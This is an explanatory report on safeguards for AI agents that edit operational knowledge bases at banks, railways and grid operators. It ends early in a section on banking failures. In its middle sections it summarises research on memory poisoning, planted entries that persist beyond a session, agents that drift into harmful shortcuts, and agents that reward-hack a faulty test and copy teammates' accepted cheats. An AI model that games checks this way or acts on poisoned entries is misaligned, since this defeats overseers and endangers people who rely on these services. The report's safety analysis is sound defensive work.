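# Safeguards for AI agents that change operational knowledge bases in banking, rail and power

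## What an operational knowledge base is and how AI agents come to change it

An operational knowledge base is the collection of facts, procedures and rules that people and software consult when they run a service. Banks use one to fight fraud, railways to dispatch trains and repair signals, and power companies to keep the flow on each line within safe limits. It is usually spread across several places, such as a database, a set of manuals, and a list of limits inside the program that checks payments or power flows. Each item is called an entry, such as a power line's rating, a step in a repair procedure, or the amount above which a bank holds a payment.

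People and conventional software used to write all of these entries, but AI agents now write some of them. An AI agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce text) that plans and acts through software tools, with limited or no human direction at each step. Because a wrong entry can block honest payments, delay trains or overload equipment, companies that use agents need safeguards: limits on what an agent may edit, checks before an edit takes effect, a way to undo wrong edits, and a record of what happened. How strict these safeguards should be depends on the kind of entry the agent edits and who relies on it.

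### Three kinds of content

Some entries are facts about the current state of the service. Others are procedures, which list the steps for a given situation. The rest are rules and limits on what the service may do. The entries in this table are invented, but banks, railways and grid operators all keep entries of these types.

| | Bank | Railway | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | A customer reported this card stolen at 14:05 | The 10:50 alarm at signal 12 is still active | Line B is out of service for repair until Friday |
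| Procedure | Before releasing a held payment, phone the customer on the number on file | If a signal cable's insulation fails, move the circuit to the spare cable, then test the signal | Before approving an outage, simulate the loss of each neighbouring line |
| Rule or limit | Hold any first payment above $5,000 to a new payee | 40 km/h between kilometre posts 12 and 13 until further notice | Line A may carry 400 MW |

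The kinds of entry differ in what makes them right. A fact is right if it matches the current state of the world, which may change within minutes. A procedure is right if following it works. A rule or limit is partly a decision by someone with the authority to weigh fraud losses against the annoyance of honest customers, or extra capacity against a margin of safety. A fresh observation is therefore enough to correct a fact but not to justify a new limit, which also depends on how much risk the company will accept. Some entries overlap these kinds, such as a temporary speed restriction, which is a limit that also reflects the current condition of the track.

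### How an agent retrieves entries and how it writes them

A language model has no built-in access to information about this morning's outages or a bank's current thresholds, so software has to fetch the relevant entries and place them in the prompt, the text the model works from. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the stored documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts each incoming question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the prompt.

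Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe such a tool at the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. An operator can ask which maintenance requests might limit Path 66, a major route between California and Oregon, the next day. The answer cites particular requests and operating procedures, which the operator can look up.

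One weakness of this kind of retrieval that matters for editing is that the index is a copy, which goes out of date. Gil Peleg, writing about bank mainframes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What agents look like when the data can't leave the building*, argues that for operational decisions a stale answer can be worse than none, because an hour-old figure looks just as plausible as a current one. Peleg proposes letting the agent read the live record through a tool instead, but this adds delay and puts extra load on a production system that may already be at its daily peak.

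The other weakness is that passages with similar meanings can concern different equipment. Yoshimura and Nonaka, researchers at the Japanese industrial group Hitachi, give an example in *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG* (2026) from a trial Hitachi ran with the air-conditioner maker Daikin. Workers reported that weighing cylinder 2 had taken in 530 g of refrigerant instead of 500 g. A similar past record concerned cylinder 1, which had taken in too little because a valve had worn. From the past records alone, the model could suggest a valve fault but not identify which valve.

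Hitachi then converted the plant's drawings into a knowledge graph, a stored map of which part connects to which, and added a method of accident analysis that traces how parts of a system control one another. The tool could now name specific valves serving cylinder 2. Yoshimura and Nonaka report that its recall, the share of the experts' answers that appeared in its output, rose from 67% to 90%. These figures are the supplier's own and come from factory work, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a railway or a grid. Mixing up neighbouring pieces of equipment is still a general hazard.

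An agent writes through tools too. The model produces a structured request containing the name of an entry, a new value and perhaps a reason, and ordinary software carries it out. An agent can therefore change an entry only where someone has built a tool that allows it and granted permission. According to Peleg, mainframes offer no general command line through which an agent could improvise access to a record, so engineers must deliberately build and authorise each capability.

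The write path is the series of steps by which something an agent observes becomes a stored entry that guides later decisions. The agent reads a message or measurement, interprets it, picks the entry it seems to concern and sends a write request. The store saves the new value, and other people and programs retrieve it later. An agent can also write an entry in ways that hardly look like editing, such as turning a radio call into a line of an incident log. Software that works out a diagnostic model from a manual also writes an entry. A Hitachi product for equipment makers and factories does this and also incorporates findings from the site.

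### An illustrative case: the limit on line A

This example and its figures are invented. Two power lines, A and B, connect the same two substations. The knowledge base lists a limit of 400 MW for line A, the most that operators will let it carry before its conductors get too hot. Real operators often state ratings in amperes or megavolt-amperes, but megawatts keep the arithmetic simple. A crew finishes repairing line B and files a note with a figure of 460 MW. An agent that keeps ratings current reads the note, assumes it is about line A, and raises line A's stored limit to 460 MW.

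Changing the limit does not change how much heat the conductors can stand, but other people and programs now work from the new number. Suppose the next day's schedule would send 440 MW down line A. The scheduling software would have rejected that plan for exceeding the old limit by 10%, but it accepts the plan under the new limit of 460 MW. A second agent uses the same limit to judge whether another line can come out of service for maintenance. An engineer adds the limits of A and B to get a limit for the whole route. This is a derived entry, meaning one computed from another entry, and it may be wrong if its source was wrong. Neither the engineer nor the second agent saw the repair note.

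*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article by Khuhro from the software supplier OATI, describes a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory design in which agents call conventional power-flow programs to look for overloaded lines. Such a program compares the flow it computes with the stored limit, so if the limit stored for line A is too high, the program can compute the flow correctly and still pass an unsafe plan.

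A single action has a narrower reach. If the agent had wrongly asked a power station for an extra 60 MW for one hour, the instruction would have lapsed at the end of that hour. The edited limit stays in force until someone corrects it, and the error affects every decision that uses it until then. In banking, an agent that wrongly holds a single payment inconveniences one customer. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia processes more than 20 million payments a day on average (CommBank, 2026), so a rule that wrongly held one in every 10,000 would hold about 2,000 a day.

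Entries can also affect decisions long after the event that produced them. California ISO staff use the details of each maintenance request in market operations and reliability studies, and completed requests then serve as a historical reference, according to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan. *鉄道信号システム故障時のAIによる復旧支援システム*, a prize citation from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes a tool by Hitachi and the railway company JR East that uses old failure records. As staff write up a new signalling fault, the tool finds similar past cases and suggests a cause and a remedy. A mistaken diagnosis in an old report could therefore lead to wrong advice about a different signal years later.

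### Editing stored text and retraining the model

An agent's output depends on the text in its prompt and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Editing the knowledge base, as the agent did when it raised line A's limit, changes that text without retraining the model, so the weights stay the same.

An edit to the knowledge base takes effect the next time anyone retrieves the entry, while retraining a model is a separate engineering job. A person can also compare the old value with the new one and restore the old one, whereas nobody can point to the particular weights that hold a line's rating. Retraining changes the behaviour of one model, but a new limit for line A also changes what the scheduling software accepts and what the engineer reads on the screen.

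JR East's *信号通信設備に「鉄道版生成AI」を活用し輸送のさらなる安定性向上を実現します* (2025), an announcement of new AI tools for signalling and communications equipment, shows how much easier updating can become. The railway's existing fault-support system used conventional machine learning, and the manufacturer had to register new reference material periodically. With the generative version, railway staff can add past cases and manuals themselves every day. This keeps the material more current, but it also removes a slow step in which someone outside the control room handled the material before it was added.

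Grid engineers deliberately keep the two processes separate. According to Khuhro, a panel at a 2026 power-engineering conference was asked whether the model updates in real time. The panel answered that operators' feedback should guide later development of the product, and that a control room needs too much reproducibility and validation to let a model update blindly against the live grid. That caution applies to the model's weights, but an agent using the same model can still answer differently the next day if someone edits the knowledge base overnight.

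Outsiders cannot always tell whether knowledge is stored in a model's weights or kept as text for retrieval. Hitachi's *日立、JR東日本における輸送の安定性向上に向け、鉄道運行管理システムにて初めてAIエージェントを活用する共同検証に合意* (2025) announced a trial on Tokyo's train-control system and a plan to build a specialised language model by taking in specifications, equipment documents and operating know-how. It did not specify how much of this would go into the weights and how much would remain as text for retrieval. An operator who later finds a mistake in one of those documents would need to know, because correcting the text does not correct a model already trained on it.

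### What agents do in the three sectors today

An agent can have read-only access to the knowledge base, propose edits for a person to approve, or apply edits itself. Operators' documents include an example of each, although the agent that applies its own edits writes an incident log and does not set limits.

California ISO's agents read and advise. In the pilot phase, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote that the tool would flag anomalies in new maintenance requests and recommend next steps, while operators would make the final decision. Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the system, says it has since gone into production. One agent reviews the next day's outages each night and writes a report. Another answers questions about procedures and past data, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents", but these combine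 the same analysis, monitoring and advice, and "autonomous" seems to mean that an event can start them without a person asking. Human reviewers keep final authority throughout. Neither account describes an agent altering a maintenance request or a line limit.

The supplier's figures show why a grid operator wants the help. California ISO also oversees reliability across much of the western United States, and in that role receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day. Reviewing them takes analysts around 40 hours for each day of outages. Khuhro reports that the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. The two times are not directly comparable, because the eight minutes excludes the work analysts still do after the nightly run. Khuhro does not report how long that work now takes or how often the agents miss a problem.

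CommBank's AI agent proposes changes to the fraud rules in the bank's knowledge base. By the bank's own account, the agent looks for suspicious patterns in transaction and payments data, assesses how serious they are and drafts detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves new rules before they go into use. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules.

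CommBank does not report how many drafts the team rejects or how long a review takes, so it is harder to judge how much the approval step filters out. The bank does report that fraud losses fell by more than 20% between the first halves of its 2025 and 2026 financial years, but it credits its fraud-detection technology in general with "a role" in that fall. The second period ended in December 2025, four months before the bank announced the agent, so the figure is weak evidence about the agent.

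JR East's plan for signalling faults goes further by having generative AI write the incident log. In the system used on part of its Tokyo network since March 2023, a dispatcher types each log by hand, and software then suggests causes and remedies. In the new version, AI would write the log from radio calls between the dispatcher and staff on site. The software would then analyse the log together with past cases and manuals and display a probable cause, a response and an expected recovery time, while a dispatcher would give the orders.

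In the railway's sample log, staff reach a faulty signal at 09:00 and at 09:10 measure 10 volts and 1 ampere at a transformer. The software suggests that cable insulation has failed, recommends switching to a spare circuit and predicts recovery by 10:50. The agent applies edits to facts but proposes actions. JR East does not describe anyone confirming the log before the analysis begins, so a misheard voltage could go straight into the diagnosis. The error could also affect what passengers hear, because dispatchers are to use the predicted recovery time to tell them when trains will run again.

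JR East scheduled this system for the year to March 2026 and forecast that it would halve recovery times for faults whose causes are hard to find. As of April 2026, JR East and its neighbour JR West were still working towards sharing their generative-AI recovery systems, according to their joint statement, *共創で進化する鉄道電気分野の「設備のスマートメンテナンス」や「工事業務の機械化・DX」* (2026).

Hitachi's trial with JR East concerns ATOS, the system that manages conventional lines around Tokyo. When one device in ATOS fails, the devices connected to it also raise alarms, and the dispatcher has to find the source. Hitachi's agent reads the documents and suggests to the dispatcher where the fault lies and how to respond. It does not edit the knowledge base, which people fill. According to Hitachi's *鉄道の安定運行を支えるAIの進化の鍵、エスノグラファー(前編)*, ethnographers went into the workplace to uncover know-how that nobody had written down. At the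 time of that account, the trial covered only certain devices and kinds of fault. Hitachi is also introducing an agent at the works that builds its control systems, to help answer infrastructure operators' questions about faults. According to *社会インフラ制御システムの安定稼働を開発拠点から支える(前編)*, rail comes first, followed by power and sewerage.

Suppliers expect agents to do much more than this. In Hitachi's *Digital Engineering & AI Solutions* (2026), a subsidiary predicts that agents will detect problems, decide on remedies and carry out the changes with limited human involvement. Hitachi (2026) announced in July that it was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA on a platform for running whole industrial sites through many agents. The agents would draw on a shared base of engineering knowledge, and Hitachi would check their control decisions in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the site. Both documents are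 supplier claims about the future, and the platform was still in technical verification when announced. Yoshimura and Nonaka, also from Hitachi, say agents should move from assistance to autonomy only if they work within explicit safety constraints, with guaranteed real-time behaviour and monitoring that can intervene while the equipment runs.

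## How entries written by agents go wrong

The agent that raised line A's limit made its mistake early on the write path, when it decided which line the repair note was about. Other errors enter later, when an agent shortens what it has read, combines it with older entries, or treats its own past work as evidence. Researchers have studied these errors mainly in agents' "memory", the notes an agent keeps for itself from one task to the next. An agent writes to an operational knowledge base in much the same way. The studies use benchmarks and simulations, not the records of a working bank, railway or grid, so they are better evidence of how errors arise than of how often they occur.

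### The update rule

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of agents that modify themselves, express the write path as a formula:

C(t+1) = Ψ(C(t), o(t), ζ(t), r(t))

The context, C(t), is the stored text that shapes the agent's behaviour at step t. It consists of the agent's standing instructions, long-term memory, worked examples, procedure templates and notes about users. The observation, o(t), is what the agent has just read or measured. Zeta, ζ(t), is the task. The feedback, r(t), is a signal of how the task went, such as a test score, a customer's rating or a message that a program ran without errors. Psi, Ψ, is the procedure that turns these four inputs into the new context, C(t+1).

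In the line A case, C(t) holds the limit of 400 MW, o(t) is the crew's note giving 460 MW, and ζ(t) is the instruction to keep ratings current. After the update, C(t+1) holds 460 MW. The formula has no term for whether an entry is true. The agent could learn of the mistake only from the feedback, r(t), which might just be the database's confirmation that it saved the new value.

Lin and colleagues divide the procedure for long-term memory into three steps: condensing what happened into an entry, storing the entry, and retrieving it for a later task. The process is a loop because what the agent does after retrieving an entry affects what it observes next.

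| Step | What happens | How an error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The agent reads a note, message or measurement | The note is out of date or concerns other equipment |
| Summarise | It writes a short entry | It draws a false lesson or drops a condition |
| Merge | The store combines new and old entries | Detail disappears, or two entries contradict each other |
| Retrieve | Software fetches entries that resemble the task | It fetches a stale entry, or one about the wrong line |
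| Act | The agent follows what it retrieved | It repeats the mistake in the entry |
| Learn | The agent stores the result as new evidence | Its own mistake now looks like confirmation |

Lin and colleagues reserve the term "self-evolving" for agents that decide for themselves when and what to change to get better results. CommBank's agent doesn't meet that definition because staff approve each new fraud rule. JR East's planned log-writer doesn't meet it either, because it would add records without trying to improve itself. The formula still describes what happens to the stores these two agents write to.

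### False lessons from true events

Agents often turn records of particular events into general facts and skills. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main way agents improve with experience. The agent has to guess which details of the event mattered, and it can guess wrong even when the record is accurate.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds of conversation and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to act as if refunds earned high ratings. The record was accurate, but the rating reflected the customer's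 satisfaction, not whether the company owed the money. A bank's agent that judged fraud rules by how few customers complained could learn in the same way to stop holding suspicious payments.

A single simulated run shows that one event can be enough, but not how often this happens. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a harmful shortcut had scored well. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring people, then told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, agents put what had scored well ahead of the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without a stored history. Because the researchers chose misleading histories, the figure measures how readily models follow a bad record and gives little indication of how often agents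 would write one.

The failure in another of their experiments is harder to guard against, because the stored lessons had nothing to do with the behaviour that changed. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With its own strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A reviewer who checked each strategy for accuracy might have passed them all, so reviewing individual entries should be combined with some test of the agent's overall behaviour.

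Shao and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on past experience without considering the current case. They tried telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and the rate of harmful shortcuts in the 40 histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, but the coding agent was still far less safe than it had been with no memory.

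### Lost detail and contradictions

One simple way to fit new notes in with old ones is to give a language model the whole set and ask for an improved version. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this failed on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks through simulated apps such as email. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

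Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They report one instance in detail, from a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, and argue that any method in which a model rewrites all the notes carries the same risk. Their alternative keeps the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. A language model proposes small additions and corrections, and ordinary code merges them, so a wrong update can damage the item it concerns but not wipe out the rest.

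This raised the average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 57.2%, even though the agent learned only from signals such as whether its code ran. Results were mixed where the agent had no reliable feedback. Learning without the correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% on a task of labelling figures in company accounts, but raised it from 67.5% to 78.5% on a financial calculation task. Keeping notes as separate items protects good notes from careless rewriting, but it also preserves bad ones.

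An agent is unlikely to rewrite a whole table of line ratings, because the table consists of separate items. The danger is greater for a runbook, an incident log or a manual, where a request to "tidy up" the text can lead the agent to rewrite all of it.

Later work suggests that summarising old material is more often useless than disastrous. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted the same machine-learning or programming task 50 or 100 times and received a score after each attempt. The agents ran on two GPT-6 models and an older open model. Those that kept a running summary of their older attempts scored on average 0.3% better than those that forgot the oldest ones, and at worst 1.7% lower. Agents that kept a separate digest of every attempt, and could reopen any attempt in full, scored 8.6% better and did best with every model on both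 benchmarks. The running summary followed a fixed structure and left recent attempts intact, which may explain why the scores show nothing like the collapse to 122 tokens. These results still favour keeping individual records that agents can reopen.

When an agent summarises an entry, it may leave out details that operators need. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, points out that a summary can lose the exact identifier or date a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. For example, an agent might condense "40 km/h between kilometre posts 12 and 13 until further notice" to "trains run slowly near kilometre post 12". The summary is true, but a dispatcher cannot set a speed from it.

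Merging can also go wrong when software looks for duplicates. Tam and colleagues merged lessons whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This improved scores by 2.2% on average. The same rule would be risky for equipment records, because "Line A may carry 400 MW" and "Line B may carry 400 MW" differ by one letter but describe different conductors.

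If the store adds new entries without replacing old ones, contradictions build up. Line A might then have a limit of 400 MW in one entry and 460 MW in another, and which one an agent sees could depend on the wording of its question. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches the query more closely, and that often nothing marks the old entry as expired.

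Deleting old entries can remove knowledge that is needed only in rare emergencies. The most successful deletion rule that Tam and colleagues tried removed any lesson the agent had ignored for five attempts in a row, and it raised scores by 4.1% on average. An infrastructure company could not adopt that rule as it stands, because the procedure for restarting a grid after a total blackout may go unused for decades. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that ranking entries by how much they help with typical tasks will gradually eliminate warnings that matter only in rare and dangerous cases.

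### How agents repeat stored mistakes

Agents tend to follow retrieved examples closely, which can improve or worsen their results. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They called this experience-following and tested how it affects agents that learn from their own attempts.

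The experiments used three agents: one that answers questions from hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on networked devices. Each worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents started with the same 100 to 180 examples and differed in which of their own attempts they then saved.

| What the agent saved | Hospital records (accuracy) | Driving (success rate) | Network attacks (accuracy) |
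|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an AI judge accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every attempt led to worse results than saving none. To test whether stored mistakes were the cause, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and it immediately did better. When the agent had saved every attempt or relied on the AI judge, it fell further behind this corrected version over time. With the strict check, it caught up and overtook the corrected version after about 2,000 tasks.

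Deleting records that had led to poor results helped only when the agent could recognise a poor result. Deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the AI judge, because the judge sometimes deleted good records. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so these percentages will not apply to them, although the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same copying.

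The strict check is hard to reproduce in practice. Xiong and colleagues simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing each attempt with a known answer, but a bank may not learn for weeks whether a payment it released was fraudulent. If a power line's limit is set too high, it causes no trouble on mild days with light flows, so a run of such days would look like evidence that the limit is right. Checks that do not require waiting for the outcome, such as trying a change on past cases, are part of testing edits before they take effect.

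### How errors return after deletion

An agent's mistakes can outlast the entry that caused them. If an agent stores a bad rule, follows it on several tasks, and later studies the records of those tasks for lessons, it may derive the same rule again, even if someone has since deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

Researchers compared ways for agents to remember past tasks, using three open models and three benchmarks (household chores in a text-based world, online shopping, and school science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks before being tested on separate tasks. Agents that stored only records of what they had done and how it turned out succeeded in 53.5% of tests on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored the rules they had drawn from those records and 49.3% for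 agents that stored both. The best design, which reached 59.9%, kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when that seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards.

A more direct comparison held the method fixed and changed only whether the agent kept its guidance:

| Model and benchmark | Success when it discarded guidance | Success when it stored guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
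| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding did better in all four settings, though by very different margins. It is less certain whether error reproduction explains the gap. For each new rule, Wang and colleagues traced which stored rules had been in the prompt when the agent produced the records behind it. They counted a rule as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, a new rule was more likely to be suspect if one of those earlier rules was, by as much as 55 percentage points. But a sound rule for difficult tasks would also be counted as suspect. Wang and colleagues lacked the group sizes and event logs needed to check the pattern, and they do not present it as proof of cause.

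In a test with planted rules, wrong rules had little immediate effect. An agent succeeded on 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. With so few tasks, the difference between no rules and incorrect rules is about one task. Lacking the correct rules reduced success more than adding incorrect ones did.

This also explains why the findings are not a case against all stored rules. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule before the shopping agent could save it, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Tam and colleagues gained 3.0% by turning proven lessons into standing rules. Their agents reused those lessons on the same task and received a score after every attempt, while Wang and colleagues' agents carried rules to new tasks. A lesson seems safer to keep when it is used in conditions close to those that produced it and the agent soon learns whether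 it works.

An operator could let an agent keep case records and treat its own generalisations as temporary. But line A's limit can't be temporary, because the scheduling software and the engineers must all use the same number tomorrow. Entries that must last therefore need a stronger check than an agent's private notes. After a wrong entry is corrected, someone also has to find the decisions and records that resulted from it.

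### Planted material

The errors described so far were accidental, but someone could also cause them deliberately through memory poisoning, which means planting false material that an agent saves and later acts on. A forged repair note would change line A's limit through the same process as the genuine note that the agent misread.

An ordinary prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, usually loses its effect when the session ends. But according to Lin and colleagues, material that an agent has saved can influence decisions long after the attacker has gone, and other agents that share the store can pick it up. The attacker may need no special access. Depending on the system, false material can enter through an ordinary user's messages, a document the agent retrieves, the scores it learns from, third-party software, or another agent.

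Lin and colleagues tested two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, in 40 attack scenarios. Hermes, which has self-modification built into its design, exposed 3.5 times as many kinds of weakness as OpenClaw, where self-modification is an add-on. All 40 planted items persisted in Hermes, and its security scanner blocked only one of 40. These two counts must come from different runs, unless the blocked item got in another way. They also cover only one system, and a persistent item causes harm only if a later task retrieves it and the agent acts on it.

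Shao and colleagues measured a related weakness in agents that adopt software from the internet as new tools. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to package them for reuse. Qwen3-235B refused most often, at 7.3% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.3%. When the agents were told to assess each project's safety before packaging it, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the failure therefore came from models not checking for problems unless told to. Even with that instruction, nearly a third of the malicious samples got through, so the check is not sufficient on its own.

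Lin and colleagues argue that once an agent starts acting on a planted entry, its own later records will agree with that entry, so the false material will look less and less unusual to filters that inspect entries as the agent saves them. They divide the weaknesses of self-evolving agents into 25 categories and judge that 17 have no effective defence, seven have inadequate ones and one has a partial remedy. These are security researchers' judgements from a literature review, not test results, and they concern agents that approve their own changes. A rule that line ratings may come only from a named engineering system would work without detecting forgeries, because it would exclude every repair note, genuine or not.

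### Spread between agents

When agents share a store, one agent's behaviour can become an example for another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how work is measured. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

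With GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Teams shared a file that listed each member's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when a sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

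Labelling the cheat as a mistake reduced copying but did not stop it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and let through only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that the accepted label acts as permission and that the example supplies a working method. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. This suggests storing a knowledge base's rejected edits where auditors can read them but agents do not retrieve them.

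Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without a label showing whether anyone had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

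Warnings worked better than labels, but their effect depended on when and where they appeared. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, the cheating rate was 12% after three rounds. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. A message in the team's chat reduced cheating, but a note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference. An operator who corrects a wrong entry may need to alert the agents that use it, because a comment beside the entry might have no effect.

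The behaviour was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, much lower than the 70% with the full conversation.

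Vaid tested agents only on programming problems, each with one faulty test, and not on infrastructure operations. In most experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat. If an agent at a bank widened a fraud threshold to clear a backlog and the change was accepted, other agents might follow its example, but nobody has shown this in a bank. The experiments give a reason to test agents together, with access to each other's accepted work, because tests of a single agent would have missed most of the cheating.

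### Authority, provenance and recovery

An entry can be easy to find and still not show whether an agent should act on it. Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask about anything an agent stores. Asking them about line A's limit after the mistaken edit shows how much information is missing when an entry records only a number.

| Property | Question | Line A's limit of 460 MW |
|---|---|---|
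| Authority | What entitles this entry to guide an action? | The agent had permission to write, but no engineer had approved 460 MW for line A |
| Scope | Who may use it, and for what? | Schedulers, outage planners and engineers all rely on it |
| Mutability | Who can revise, replace or lock it? | An agent could replace it on the strength of one note |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, when, and through what processing? | It came from a crew's note about line B |
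| Recoverability | Can someone restore it and repair what followed? | Staff can restore 400 MW if the store kept it, but must repair the schedule separately |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a rule or a command? | Software enforces it as a limit, although the note was only evidence |

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers focus much more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, repairing it or giving it up. They call validation "the missing gate" and rollback "the rarest capability". The survey did not measure how well commercial products perform, so it cannot establish that today's systems are good at retrieval or bad at recovery. They also describe their collection as a limited map of the field, not a complete count.

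The experiments on memory fit that pattern, since most of them score an agent on whether it completes the next task. An agent that guesses the right limit therefore scores the same as one that got it from an approved source. Ding and colleagues have drafted a test that would instead score how a system changes and repairs what it has stored, and in a pilot they found that current memory software does not expose some information about authority and recovery. They want such systems to guarantee, among other things, that a deletion also applies to whatever the system derived from the deleted entry, and that staff can trace a rollback. A conventional database can restore yesterday's value for line A, but it can meet the requirement for derived entries only if someone recorded which schedules and route limits depended on that value.

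## How a wrong entry becomes a failed service in banking, rail and power

A wrong entry does no harm until a person or program acts on it. Nothing on the grid changed when the agent raised line A's limit to 460 MW. The damage depends on what acts on the entry, how soon, whether any protection works without relying on the same entry, and how much of the result people can reverse. The table follows three invented mistakes. A bank's threshold for holding first payments to a new payee rises from $5,000 to $50,000, a 30 km/h limit at a level crossing disappears from a railway's records, and line A gets its false limit.

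| | Bank | Railway | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reads the entry | Software that screens payments | The computer that sends speed limits to trains | Scheduling software, outage planners and engineers |
| How soon it acts | Within seconds | When the next train approaches | At the next schedule or study, though the harm may wait until another line fails |
| What else might prevent harm | Other fraud rules, or a customer who notices in time | A sign beside the track, or a driver who remembers the limit | Relays that disconnect a faulty line |
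| What nobody can reverse | A thief's withdrawal of the money | An injury | Hours without electricity |

Official investigations and company reports give the causes of four failures: at a share-trading firm in 2012, on a Welsh railway in 2017, on the North American grid in 2003, and on millions of Windows computers in 2024. In each case, people or conventional software, not an AI agent, put the wrong data or the faulty change into service. Everything that happened next still applies to agents, because a payment filter or a train's computer follows an entry in the same way whoever wrote it. The cases don't show how often agents would make such mistakes.

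### Banking: losses in minutes

A bank holds honest payments if its fraud threshold is too low and releases fraudulent ones if it is too high. CommBank handles about 230 payments a second on average, so an error in a new rule could affect customers almost immediately.

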